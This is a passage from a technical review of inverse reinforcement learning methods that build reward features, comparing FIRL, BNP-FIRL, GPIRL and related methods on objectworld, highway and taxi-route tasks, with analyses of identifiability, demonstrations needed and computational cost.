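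In the three-room example, FIRL's first split, on a alone, would lead the agent to avoid even the good centre in room 1. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 10 starting from that centre and 9 from each of its four arms. The learned policy has a value of 1 from the centre, where it collects one reward before leaving, and 0 from the arms. The difference is 9 in each of these five cells and 0 in the other ten, so the EVD is 45/15 = 3.

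A learned reward can have an EVD of zero and still be wrong. FIRL's final reward in that example gave bad cells −1 instead of −2, but its EVD is zero because the agent never has to weigh bad cells against good ones in those rooms. Suppose that in a new environment a strip of bad cells separates the agent from a good cell, where it could stay forever. If moves never fail and γ = 0.9, crossing is worthwhile under the true reward only if the strip is at most three cells wide, but under the learned reward it is worthwhile up to a width of six. An agent that crosses a six-cell strip gets about 3.65 less discounted true reward than if it had stayed put.

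For this reason, many studies also compute the EVD in transfer environments, which are new environments of the same kind. The method gets no new demonstrations there and applies the reward it has already learned. A reward that depends on the wrong features can do well in the training environment and badly in the transfer environments.

The EVD grows with the scale of the true reward and with γ, so figures from studies with different settings are not comparable. It is mainly useful for ranking methods within one study.

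### FIRL against a Gaussian process

Levine and colleagues used both tests in their 2011 paper on GPIRL. GPIRL gives similar rewards to states with similar feature values, and it learns how much each feature counts towards that similarity. This lets it represent nonlinear rewards and ignore irrelevant features, but it doesn't produce formulas.

They compared GPIRL with FIRL and with maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt). MaxEnt is a widely used method with linear rewards, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The main test used objectworlds of 32 by 32 cells and between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each. They repeated each test 8 times with different random grids and evaluated every learned reward on 4 further grids. These objectworlds had two inner and two outer colours, which gave 128 atomic features. A second series of tests used 32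 demonstrations and up to 12 inner and 12 outer colours, or 768 atomic features.

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, and extra colours did not change this. FIRL improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse than GPIRL.

Levine and colleagues think the likely reason is that the expert was not optimal. They sampled the demonstrations from a noisy policy, and FIRL does not account for such noise. In the example they show, FIRL learned an overly complex reward that would have made the expert's mistakes optimal.

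The test favoured GPIRL because the noisy policy followed the same model of behaviour that GPIRL (like MaxEnt) assumes. Human demonstrations are a fairer check. On a simulated highway, people tried to drive as fast as possible without exceeding double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. GPIRL again came closest to the intended behaviour and did about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones.

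The synthetic version of this highway task also shows why it matters to test learned rewards on new roads. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the highways it had learned from, but much better on new ones. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the original highways but didn't match the true reward.

The same three people developed FIRL and GPIRL, so FIRL's results are less likely to be due to careless tuning than they would be if FIRL were a rival's method. FIRL also consistently outperformed the boosting methods MMPBoost and LEARCH in this study.

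### BNP-FIRL against both

Choi and Kim's 2013 experiments on objectworld also used grids of 32 by 32 cells, but with longer demonstrations of 20 steps. They trained on 10 random grids and tested each learned reward on 10 new ones. One series of experiments fixed the number of colours at 4 and varied the number of demonstrations, and the other used 50 demonstrations and varied the number of colours.

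They ran each test twice, once with an optimal expert and once with an ε-greedy expert. With ε = 0.2, about 200 of the 1,000 actions in 50 demonstrations are random. If only one of the five actions is best, a random choice is right a fifth of the time, which leaves about 160 mistakes.

They also tested the methods on a highway with police cars, where the expert drives as fast as possible but avoids speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police car. The methods were given 200 time steps of driving by an optimal expert.

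| Test | BNP-FIRL compared with FIRL | BNP-FIRL compared with GPIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Objectworld, optimal expert | Better | About equal |
| Objectworld, 20% random actions | Better | Better |
| Highway, optimal expert | Better | Slightly worse |

FIRL still lagged behind when the expert was optimal, which suggests that noisy demonstrations, the explanation given in 2011, were not its only problem. Choi and Kim attribute the gap mainly to FIRL's limit of one composite feature per state. But the objectworld rule doesn't need overlapping features, since a tree with three leaves can represent it.

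It seems more likely that FIRL failed to find that tree. Its constraints are less reliable when moves can fail, as they do in objectworld, and it makes splits one at a time, which can pick up irrelevant features. Neither study tests these explanations separately.

Choi and Kim attribute BNP-FIRL's advantage in the noisy case to its particularly robust likelihood. This plausibly explains why it beats FIRL, which has no likelihood. It is less convincing for GPIRL, whose similar likelihood also assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than harmless ones. It could also matter that BNP-FIRL averages the reward over many samples, whereas GPIRL uses its single best fit, and that BNP-FIRL's formulas have exactly the same form as the true rule.

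On the highway, BNP-FIRL and GPIRL both learned rewards that looked very similar to the true one, while FIRL's looked very different. The highway rule is somewhat harder to write as conjunctions than the objectworld rule. The penalty alone takes four formulas with two literals each, since it applies at speed 3 or 4 near a police car or police motorcycle. That might be why BNP-FIRL did slightly worse than GPIRL here.

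### The features BNP-FIRL found in objectworld

Choi and Kim also print the formulas from one learned objectworld reward. They use a and b from the objectworld rule (near colour 1 and near colour 2) and a third atomic feature, written here as d, which is true when the nearest object of colour 3 is less than 9 cells away.

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| a∧b | 8.61 |
| a∧¬b | −11.53 |
| a∧¬b∧d | −7.29 |
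| ¬d | 0.51 |

FIRL produced 21 features, while an exact tree needs only three. BNP-FIRL produced four, which include both parts of the true rule with the correct distance thresholds out of the 32 available for each colour. But two of the four formulas include colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward.

To see how much this matters, we have to add up the weights of all the formulas that hold in each kind of cell:

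| Kind of cell | Near colour 3 (d) | Far from colour 3 (¬d) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a∧b | 8.61 | 9.12 | 1 |
| a∧¬b | −18.82 | −11.02 | −2 |
| ¬a | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |

The ranking is right in both columns, with good cells above neutral ones and neutral above bad. The best policy depends on the ratio of the good cells' reward to the bad cells' reward, each measured from the neutral cells in the same column, and not on the overall scale. Near colour 3 the ratio is 8.61 to −18.82, or 1 to −2.19, which is close to the true 1 to −2. Far from colour 3 it is 8.61 to −11.53, or 1 to −1.34.

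So the learned reward penalises bad cells too little when they are far from colour 3. In the earlier example with the strip of bad cells, an agent using this reward would act correctly near colour 3, where crossing is worthwhile up to a width of three. Far from colour 3, it would also cross strips of four or five cells, which it should avoid.

This error may affect a minority of cells. About 250 cells, a quarter of the grid, are at a straight-line distance of less than 9 from an object in open space, so a few objects of colour 3 would cover most of the grid. The 0.51 for being far from colour 3 matters even less. It gives the agent a slight preference among neutral cells, which are all worth the same, so by itself it does not reduce the true reward the agent receives.

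The extra penalty of −7.29 probably arises because the size of a large penalty is hard to infer from the demonstrations. Once a penalty is big enough that the expert would almost always avoid a cell, making it bigger hardly changes the likelihood. The sampler can then attach some of the penalty to an irrelevant literal without fitting the demonstrations any worse. Averaging over samples, as Choi and Kim did to compute the EVD, could reduce these spurious penalties.

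Picking these formulas out of so many candidates is impressive, but the true reward was made of conjunctions of atomic features from a list that Choi and Kim had supplied, which included both thresholds. The experiment therefore shows that BNP-FIRL can find a short logical rule when one exists. It doesn't test how well the method works when the expert's preferences don't have that form, or when the list lacks the right threshold.

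### Predicting taxi routes

Choi and Kim's last experiment used real drivers, whose true reward nobody knows. They selected 500 trips by 10 taxis from GPS traces of taxis in San Francisco, covering 1,137 miles in total. After matching the traces to a map of 20,531 road segments, they tried to predict each driver's route from its start and destination.

In their model, every road segment is a state and every choice at an intersection is an action. All weights are negative, so the driver wants to reach the destination with a low total penalty. Each trip has its own MDP because the destinations differ, but all trips share the same features and weights.

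The 18 atomic features describe the type of road, the speed limit, the number of lanes, whether the road is one-way, and the angle of the turn. They can form about 387 million conjunctions.

Choi and Kim compared BNP-FIRL with four alternatives. One takes the shortest path. Another sets the weights heuristically from how often each feature occurs in the traces. The other two are MaxEnt and a version of Bayesian IRL that estimates the most probable set of weights. Both learn one weight for each atomic feature and build no composite features.

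All results come from 5-fold cross-validation. Each method learns from four fifths of the data and predicts the remaining fifth, and this is repeated until every fifth has been predicted. Turn accuracy is the share of correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance that follows the correct roads. Numbers in brackets are standard errors.

| Method | Turns predicted (%) | Routes predicted (%) |
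|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 (0.14) | 32.91 (0.21) |
| Heuristic weights | 83.79 (0.21) | 43.42 (0.23) |
| MaxEnt, atomic features | 80.27 (0.67) | 42.80 (1.07) |
| Bayesian IRL, atomic features | 84.97 (0.58) | 46.87 (0.92) |
| BNP-FIRL, best sample | 86.22 (0.24) | 48.42 (0.54) |
| BNP-FIRL, average of samples | 86.28 (0.18) | 48.70 (0.70) |

Route accuracy is much lower than turn accuracy because one wrong turn can put the rest of the predicted route on different roads. If each choice had an independent 86% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be about 22%.

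BNP-FIRL did best on both measures, but weighting the atomic features, without any composite ones, accounted for about seven eighths of the improvement over the shortest path. Bayesian IRL on the atomic features raised turn accuracy by 7.91 percentage points, and BNP-FIRL added another 1.31. For routes, the gains were 13.96 and 1.83 points.

The remaining gain is also somewhat uncertain. If we treat the two results as independent, the difference in turn accuracy is about 2.2 times its standard error, and the difference in route accuracy is about 1.6 times. Both methods predicted the same trips, so a trip-by-trip comparison could show more clearly whether the gain is real, but Choi and Kim don't report one.

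### What the composite features add

The learned formulas help to explain why the gain is modest:

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| hard left turn | −2.40 |
| highway ∧ ¬secondary street ∧ ¬below 20 mph ∧ ¬soft right turn ∧ ¬straight | −1.98 |
| above 40 mph | −1.38 |
| ¬highway ∧ ¬one-way | −0.41 |
| highway | −0.27 |
| ¬straight | −0.24 |
| ¬below 20 mph ∧ ¬2 lanes ∧ ¬one-way | −0.21 |
| 20–30 mph | −0.12 |
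| primary street | −0.11 |

Six of the nine formulas are single literals. Five of these are atomic features that Choi and Kim supplied, and a linear method could use them directly. The sixth, "not straight", is equivalent to giving equal weights to the other five turn angles. Only the other three formulas can express something a weighted sum of atomic features can't.

The most interesting of the three formulas has five literals, but two of them add little, because a highway isn't a secondary street and rarely has a limit below 20 mph. With the other three, the formula penalises any turn on a highway except a soft right, which Choi and Kim interpret as taking an exit ramp. So the penalty for a turn depends on the type of road, just as the value of being near colour 1 in objectworld depends on colour 2. But the average trip was only 2.27 miles long, and the drivers seem to have preferred ordinary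 streets, so this formula may not have affected many predictions.

The weights are easy to interpret. Going straight along a one-way primary street with a limit of 20–30 mph carries a penalty of 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23 per segment. A hard left adds 2.40 + 0.24 = 2.64, as much as 11 or 12 of those segments. Going straight on a one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph carries a penalty of 1.65 per segment. Taxi drivers might well choose highways on longer trips, so this last figure doesn't imply a general dislike of them.

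Going straight along a one-way secondary street with a limit of 30–40 mph satisfies none of the nine formulas, so its reward is zero. Choi and Kim wanted the reward to be negative everywhere except at the destination, but negative weights don't guarantee this when none of the features apply. The features they list also leave out the length of a segment, so a long block gets the same reward as a short one of the same kind.

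The comparison isn't a clean test of composite features either, because BNP-FIRL and the Bayesian baseline differ in how they search for weights as well as in which features they can use. BNP-FIRL's best single sample did almost as well as the average over samples, so averaging doesn't explain the gain. Running BNP-FIRL's sampler with every formula limited to one literal would have been more informative.

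Choi and Kim did not run FIRL or GPIRL on the taxi data because neither was easy to adapt to many MDPs that share one reward. The taxi results are therefore evidence that composite features can help a little on a real task, but not that BNP-FIRL is the best way to find them.

### Neural networks found by evolutionary search

Levine and colleagues released a MATLAB toolkit with GPIRL, and Choi and Kim released an extension of it. Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used both to compare BNP-FIRL with neural networks. They left out FIRL because GPIRL had consistently outperformed it.

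Their networks come from NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with a population of very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They used it in two ways:

- NEAT-IRL evolves a network that takes a state's features and outputs its value. Networks score better the more often the resulting policy agrees with the demonstrated actions.
- BNP-FIRL(NEAT) runs BNP-FIRL first and collects its sampled rewards. An evolved network then combines these samples into one reward, in place of the usual average.

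The main tests used grids of 16 by 16 cells with up to eight demonstrations of four steps each. Unlike in objectworld, the atomic features encode only a cell's row and column, and each cell gets its own random reward, so there is generally no short rule to find. Budhraja and Oates measured how often the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. Random guessing among the five actions would differ 80% of the time. They did not test transfer.

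The ranking depended on the setting. In an ordinary MDP without random actions, GPIRL did best. When 30% of actions were random, BNP-FIRL, BNP-FIRL(NEAT) and GPIRL performed similarly. BNP-FIRL had a clearer lead over GPIRL in "linear" MDPs, a class in which the agent is penalized for departing from a default behaviour. Budhraja and Oates write that BNP-FIRL was consistently better than GPIRL, but their result for ordinary MDPs without random actions contradicts this.

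They also compared the two ways of combining BNP-FIRL's samples on small grids of 4 by 4 cells, with between one and four goals. Each figure is an average misprediction rate over 1,000 runs:

| Goals | BNP-FIRL, average of samples | BNP-FIRL(NEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 46.7% |

The average did better than the network with one goal and worse with three or four. With two goals, the difference was not statistically significant. On a 16 by 16 grid with a goal in each corner, the network reduced mispredictions from 30.7% to 26.7%.

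The increase in both columns is more striking than the difference between them. With row and column features, a formula can select only a rectangle of cells, so each separate goal usually needs its own formula. Four goals on a 16-cell grid leave little regularity for any method to exploit, and the methods had only four single actions to learn from.

GPIRL was the fastest method in all four combinations of MDP type and randomness. BNP-FIRL took longer, especially when actions were partly random. Evolving a network on top of it added no noticeable time. NEAT-IRL was by far the slowest, although Budhraja and Oates say that their implementation could be made more efficient.

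### Later tests

Methods based on deep networks have since outperformed FIRL and BNP-FIRL on harder problems. There appears to be no direct comparison of the two after Choi and Kim's.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later tested BNP-FIRL on Binaryworld, a benchmark it introduced. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and the nine atomic features are the colours of the cells in the 3 by 3 block around the agent. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

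The atomic features contain all the relevant information, but the rule depends on a count, which conjunctions express very badly. Changing one cell from red to blue can turn the best reward into the worst, so a formula with two or three literals is almost useless. The paper says an exact reward needs 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions, but 252 are enough, because only the 126 patterns with four blue cells and the 126 with five need a formula. That is still far more formulas than BNP-FIRL's prior would normally favour, and each has nine literals.

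BNP-FIRL did poorly on this benchmark, so its good results on objectworld depended partly on a rule that suited it. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations than the neural network to do well here. On objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from fewer demonstrations than the network, though the network matched it when given enough.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) improved on GPIRL by stacking two Gaussian processes. The first learns a new description of the states, and the second learns the reward from it. This method beat GPIRL on objectworld, Binaryworld and a highway with police cars. The advantage on Binaryworld was largest in the transfer test. These comparisons did not include FIRL or BNP-FIRL.

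GPIRL remained a useful baseline for longer. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared it with a newer kernel-based method and a linear method in simulated benchmarks. GPIRL lost the least value at every size of state space and number of demonstrations tested. The kernel-based method was typically about 5% behind, and the linear method did worst.

*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) also test new methods on objectworld, but compare them only with MaxEnt and its deep-network version. Rusu and colleagues make a state's reward depend on the distance, in a curved space, between the state's features and a learned point. On objectworlds of 32 by 32 cells with 50 objects, this gave a lower EVD than either baseline, including on four transfer grids.

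Rusu and colleagues offer another way to find combinations of features. They fitted their reward to the paths of visitors in a museum gallery, then checked which pairs of exhibits affected the reward in a way that the exhibits' separate effects couldn't explain. All eight of the strongest pairs included exhibit 3 or exhibit 12. This method finds interactions without searching through formulas, but it produces a list of pairs rather than a rule that someone could write down. They also had only 26 visitor paths, 4 of which were for testing.

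*Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) still describes the literature on learning compact reward structures automatically as limited. That makes objectworld results more influential than they might otherwise be, but random grids are not always a good test. Katupilla and Lakshminath found that only 1 of 20 random grids contained all three colours their experts cared about. Their grids were small, 10 by 10 cells with five objects, so the problem should be less common on larger grids with more objects. But if a grid has no colour-2 object near a colour-1 object, no cell satisfies a∧b, and we can't tell from the EVD on that grid whether a method has learned the right weight for a∧b.

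## What the methods cost in demonstrations and computation

Even when a training grid contains every relevant kind of cell, irrelevant formulas may match the same cells as the right ones. The number of demonstrations a method needs therefore depends on the list of atomic features as well as the true reward. A longer list also slows the search.

### Formulas that fit by accident

With M atomic features there are 2M(M − 1) conjunctions of two literals. To estimate how many fit by chance, suppose that the demonstrations reveal which of n cells are good and that a quarter of them are. Suppose also that each atomic feature holds in half of all cells, independently of everything else. An irrelevant two-literal formula then holds in a given cell with probability 1/4, and it matches all n cells with probability (1/4)^(n/4) × (3/4)^(3n/4). Multiplying by the number of formulas gives the expected number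 of accidental fits:

| Atomic features | Two-literal formulas | 8 cells | 16 cells | 24 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1,860 | 21 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 128 | 32,512 | 362 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
| 768 | 1,178,112 | 13,105 | 146 | 1.6 |

In this idealised setting, long lists are practical. Doubling M roughly quadruples the number of formulas, but about 2.5 more cells are enough to offset the increase. Allowing three literals adds 2.7 million candidates when M is 128, which is one reason to prefer short formulas.

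Real demonstrations are much less informative. They don't label cells as good or bad, and consecutive cells on a path are neighbours, so they share most feature values. Distance thresholds such as "closer than 3" and "closer than 4" also overlap. They differ only in a narrow ring of cells around each object, and if the ring didn't affect the expert's decisions, the two are interchangeable.

BNP-FIRL's prior discourages adding a literal to a short formula. The penalty grows with the list of candidates, so it partly offsets the effect of having more of them. But it doesn't favor either of two features that fit equally well, since both incur the same penalty.

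### Features that always agree

If two atomic features hold in exactly the same cells of the training environment, swapping one for the other leaves every reward and Q value unchanged, so a learner cannot distinguish them with any amount of data from that environment.

If the two features agree in the demonstrated cells but differ elsewhere, an IRL method has slightly more evidence for telling them apart than an ordinary classifier, because the expert also chose not to visit other cells. If the expert passes up a nearby cell where only one of the features holds, that is evidence that the expert doesn't want that feature. A difference in distant cells that the expert would never have visited anyway doesn't help.

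The three-room world shows what can go wrong. Property a holds in the three centres and b holds throughout room 1. We can add an atomic feature c, "the nearest object of colour 3 is closer than 2 cells", and put the only object of colour 3 also in room 1, so that c holds in the same cells as b. The formulas a∧c and a∧¬c, with weights 1 and −2, then give every cell its true reward, so the EVD is zero.

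In the transfer environment, the colour-3 object is now in room 2, so c holds throughout room 2 and nowhere else. The true reward hasn't changed, but an agent with the learned reward avoids the good centre in room 1 and stays in the bad centre of room 2. With γ = 0.9, it loses 9 in value starting from each of the five cells in room 1 and 18 from each of the five in room 2. The EVD is (45 + 90)/15 = 9, compared with only 4.8 for an agent that never moves.

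Averaging over samples limits the error that a wrong feature can cause. If half of BNP-FIRL's samples use b and half use c, the mean reward in the new environment is −0.5 at the centres of rooms 1 and 2. The agent then avoids both centres, and the EVD is 3. The best single sample would have an EVD of either 0 or 9, depending on which feature it contained.

Physical demonstrations are also ambiguous. Bobu (2022) points out that a robot could find many explanations for a single demonstration. For example, the person might have happened to keep a cup upright, or might really like curved paths.

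Demonstrations in other environments could separate b from c, but more demonstrations in the same three rooms would not. If each new environment has one object of each colour, each placed in a random room, the two objects share a room a third of the time. The chance that they share a room in all of three new environments is 1/27, or about 4%. BNP-FIRL can already combine demonstrations from different environments, as it does for taxi trips.

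### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even unlimited data from one environment leaves the reward ambiguous. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) covers three standard models of behaviour, including an optimal expert and the likelihood that BNP-FIRL uses. Under all three, knowing the expert's policy exactly still leaves a set of rewards that explain it, called the feasible set. Rewards in this set can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

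van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, describe this set for the softmax model of behaviour that MaxEnt also uses. The rewards that best explain a policy π all have the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. On a grid of 32 by 32 cells, that leaves 1,024 numbers undetermined.

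Both results allow the reward to depend on the action. In objectworld it depends only on the state, which removes most of this freedom. To see why, compare moving to a neighbouring cell s′ with staying in s, and suppose that moves never fail. Under BNP-FIRL's likelihood,

log [π(move | s) / π(stay | s)] = ηγ [V∗(s′) − V∗(s)]

The reward r(s) cancels because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. So if η is known, exact action probabilities give the difference in value between every pair of neighbours. Those differences determine the values up to a constant, and the values determine the reward up to a constant.

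An expert who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one if the model of those mistakes is right. A perfect expert's choices show only which option has the highest value, not how much higher that value is.

In practice, nobody has exact action probabilities. Estimating them from 100 actions in each of the 1,024 cells would take 102,400 actions, but the 50 demonstrations in Choi and Kim's objectworld tests contain only 1,000. Using constructed features makes up for the missing data by treating cells with the same properties as if they had the same reward. If they don't, there may be too little data to show it. Even if we knew every cell's exact reward, we could not tell whether b or c explains it.

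Lazzati and Metelli also sort existing methods by how they choose from the feasible set. "Best-case" methods pick any reward in it, "worst-case" methods guard against the most damaging one, and "on-average" methods weight the rewards by a prior. FIRL returns a single reward, so it is closest to the best-case methods, although it prefers rewards that fit its features. BNP-FIRL is an on-average method.

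A common prior treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but this makes some policies more probable than others before any demonstrations are observed. BNP-FIRL's prior is also biased, deliberately favouring a few composite features built from a few atomic ones. This bias helps if the expert's preferences can be expressed simply using the supplied atomic features, but can mislead otherwise.

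*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses simplicity in a similar way for rewards that change over time, looking for the explanation with the fewest changes or the fewest features shared across time steps. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the first problem, as well as guarantees for policies estimated from limited data. Neither FIRL nor BNP-FIRL has a comparable result for logical formulas.

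### How many demonstrations are enough?

FIRL and BNP-FIRL appear to have no published sample-complexity guarantee, which would give a number of demonstrations sufficient to keep the error below a chosen level. Other formulations do have such guarantees. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses problems with finitely many states and actions, using a support vector machine with a penalty that favours sparse solutions. Van der Laan and colleagues give error bounds for their method, which estimates the policy by classification and the rest by regression. These bounds don't cover a search over conjunctions, in which a small change in the data can replace one formula with another.

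A learner needs at least 13 demonstrated actions to identify a pair of two-literal formulas over 128 atomic features, even if it already knows the weights. There are about 530 million such pairs, so picking out one takes about 29 bits of information, and a choice among five actions provides at most 2.3 bits. The actual number must be far higher, because most of an expert's actions are predictable from earlier ones. Even GPIRL needed 128 actions to match the true reward in objectworld.

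What the demonstrations cover probably matters more than how many there are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, support this with a result about imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator comes with a limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and it is certain to shrink the set if

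ε < α / |Z|

Here |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of the new demonstrator's discounted time spent on other pairs. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends half their discounted time on other pairs, ε has to be below 0.005. Kim and colleagues scale the rewards to add up to 1, so on a grid with 1,024 cells and five actions, this limit is about 25 times the average reward per pair.

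However, no demonstrator can rule out a constant reward, so a method still needs a margin or a prior.

### The size of FIRL's quadratic program

The operation counts below are calculated from the published equations and are not measured running times. All except those for the taxi data assume a 32 by 32 grid, five actions and 128 atomic features.

FIRL's quadratic program has 2,048 unknowns and one constraint for each of the 1,024 × 5 = 5,120 state-action pairs. The margin adds a few more constraints for the demonstrated states. Cevher lists the |S| × |A| constraints as a challenge in IRL even for small problems.

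The program is easier to solve than these totals suggest, because a solver can take advantage of its sparsity. Each constraint involves only the reward of one cell and the values of that cell and its four neighbours, so at least 99.7% of the coefficients are zero. The objective ‖r − Pr‖² links all the cells in a leaf, but adding one unknown per leaf for its mean removes most of those links.

Fitting the tree takes little computation by comparison. Testing all 128 features takes about 131,000 additions per level. FIRL repeats both steps in every round, and checking whether a leaf still needs splitting takes some extra planning.

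*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) lists FIRL and GPIRL among the IRL methods that need a lot of computation because they use reinforcement learning as a subroutine. That describes GPIRL well, but FIRL does much of its planning inside a quadratic program. This avoids repeated reinforcement learning runs, though the program grows with the number of states.

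The taxi data would have been much harder because each destination needs its own set of values. With 400 training trips over 20,531 road segments, a single optimization program could have about 8.2 million unknowns. This may partly explain why Choi and Kim found FIRL hard to adapt to this task.

### The cost of one BNP-FIRL sweep

Evaluating the likelihood takes the most computation in BNP-FIRL, because each new reward requires solving the MDP again. If the sampler stores the likelihood of its current guess, each update needs at most one new evaluation. With K formulas, one sweep needs at most 2M + 2MK + K evaluations. The figures in the last column are for α = 1, five atomic features switched on, and four formulas with two literals each. They exclude evaluations that cannot change the reward.

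| Update | Maximum | M = 128, K = 4 | Skipping unchanged rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching atomic features on or off | M | 128 | at most 128 |
| Negating literals | MK | 512 | 8 |
| Adding or removing literals | MK | 512 | 20 |
| Proposing new formulas | M | 128 | about 1 |
| Changing weights | K | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 2M + 2MK + K | 1,284 | about 160 |

When the sampler negates a literal or proposes a new formula, the reward often stays the same, so a simple check for unchanged rewards could reduce the computation in a sweep by a factor of about eight.

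These time estimates assume that each MDP is solved by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every cell. One pass over the grid takes about 25,600 multiplications. With γ = 0.9, reducing the error a thousandfold takes 66 passes, or about 1.7 million multiplications per solution. At a billion multiplications a second, 10,000 sweeps would take about six hours with 1,284 solutions per sweep, or 45 minutes with 160. With γ = 0.99, both would take about ten times as long.

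On the taxi data, M is 18 and the printed solution has K = 9, so a sweep needs up to 369 evaluations. Each evaluation can require solving a separate MDP for every destination, so with 400 trips a sweep can require up to 147,600 MDP solutions.

### Gaussian processes and boosting

GPIRL directly estimates the rewards of a set of feature values, called inducing points, and uses these estimates to predict the rewards of all other states. In each step, it builds a matrix that compares every pair of inducing points, then inverts it. According to Levine and colleagues, building the matrix takes computation proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of points, and inverting it takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of points.

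The cube of the number of inducing points is about 1.1 billion with all 1,024 cells and about 17 million with 256, or 64 times less. Levine and colleagues use the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones as inducing points. They note that a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points in principle, though nobody knows beforehand where to put them. Apart from planning, the rest of the computation grows only linearly with the number of states.

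GPIRL's main advantage is that each gradient step improves all its parameters at once. If it takes 200 steps, it evaluates about 200 rewards, fewer than the maximum for one BNP-FIRL sweep. It may need several restarts because it can get stuck at a local optimum.

Boosting requires even less computation. To build a feature, it needs one planning run per demonstration in each round, and that run only has to find one path. Levine and colleagues ran their single-feature variants of MMPBoost for 16 rounds, so building the features took only 16 such runs per demonstration. Unlike LEARCH, MMPBoost also plans repeatedly while fitting its weights.

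### When the transition model is wrong

FIRL, BNP-FIRL and GPIRL all treat the transition probabilities as given. Estimating them separately for each of the 5,120 state-action pairs, with 100 trials per pair, would take 512,000 recorded transitions. Assuming that moves work the same way everywhere would greatly reduce that number.

An error in the learner's model can also create a spurious feature. Suppose the floor is slippery and the expert keeps one cell away from bad cells in case it slips. If the learner's model does not include slips, this detour makes sense only if the neighbouring cells are bad too. The learner may then choose "closer than 4" where the true threshold is 3, and more demonstrations would strengthen the mistake.

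The method of van der Laan and colleagues avoids repeated planning, so it might allow features to be constructed with less computation. One could estimate a reward once and then search for formulas that describe it. The search would have to cover the free function v in their equation as well as the formulas, because a reward that takes two formulas to describe under one choice of v may take hundreds under another.

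### Cheaper planning and faster hardware

A more direct way to reduce computation is to start solving each MDP from the previous solution's values. If a weight changes only slightly, those values might be 100 times closer to the new solution than a fresh start would be, and value iteration would then need 22 passes instead of 66. Adding or removing a literal can change rewards by much more, so reusing the old values saves fewer passes in that case.

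Approximate planning can also reduce computation. A sampler could first test each proposal with a rough solution, then solve the MDP accurately only for those that pass, with a correction in the second test to keep the posterior exact. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that planning over a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better results faster. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the number of passes value iteration needs from 66 to 31.

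A shorter horizon can distort the weights, though. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.9 crosses three bad cells, each with a penalty of 2, to reach a cell worth 1 per step forever. For a learner using γ = 0.8, this path is optimal only if the penalty per bad cell is less than about 1.05.

Faster hardware and better solvers have made problems the size of objectworld much easier than they were in 2013. Graphics processors can update all cells at once, and several chains can run in parallel. The updates within one chain must still run in order, because each depends on the last.

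Doubling the grid's width quadruples the number of cells and doubles the number of distance thresholds, so a BNP-FIRL sweep takes about eight times as long. A computer 100 times faster can therefore handle a grid only about 4.6 times as wide in the same time, or 148 cells instead of 32, if the number of formulas and sweeps stays the same. For a robot whose state consists of several continuous quantities with 20 bins each, the same speedup allows only one more quantity.

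Extra computation could also make better use of the expert's time. Levine and colleagues suggest that GPIRL could identify states where the reward is especially uncertain, so that the expert can demonstrate there. BNP-FIRL's samples could be used the same way. In the transfer version of the three-room world, samples that use b differ from samples that use c at the centre of room 1. A single demonstration starting in one of that room's arms would show which feature matters.

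## What a person still has to design, and ways to reduce it

A person still writes the list of atomic features that FIRL and BNP-FIRL search, and makes several other choices that limit which rewards the methods can learn. More demonstrations and faster computers help with the search, but they can't add a property that the list leaves out.

### The choices behind the taxi features

The taxi study shows how many of these choices there are, even for a familiar task. Choi and Kim gave BNP-FIRL 18 yes-or-no properties of a road segment or a turn:

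| Property | Categories |
|---|---|
| Type of road | living street, secondary street, primary street, highway |
| Speed limit (mph) | under 20, 20–30, 30–40, over 40 |
| Number of lanes | 1, 2, 3 or more |
| Direction of traffic | one-way |
| Angle of the turn | hard left, soft left, straight, soft right, hard right, U-turn |

Someone had to decide that each of these might matter to a driver. The first four rows also depend on what OpenStreetMap contributors had recorded. The list omits steep hills, traffic lights and the time of day, which drivers may well care about too.

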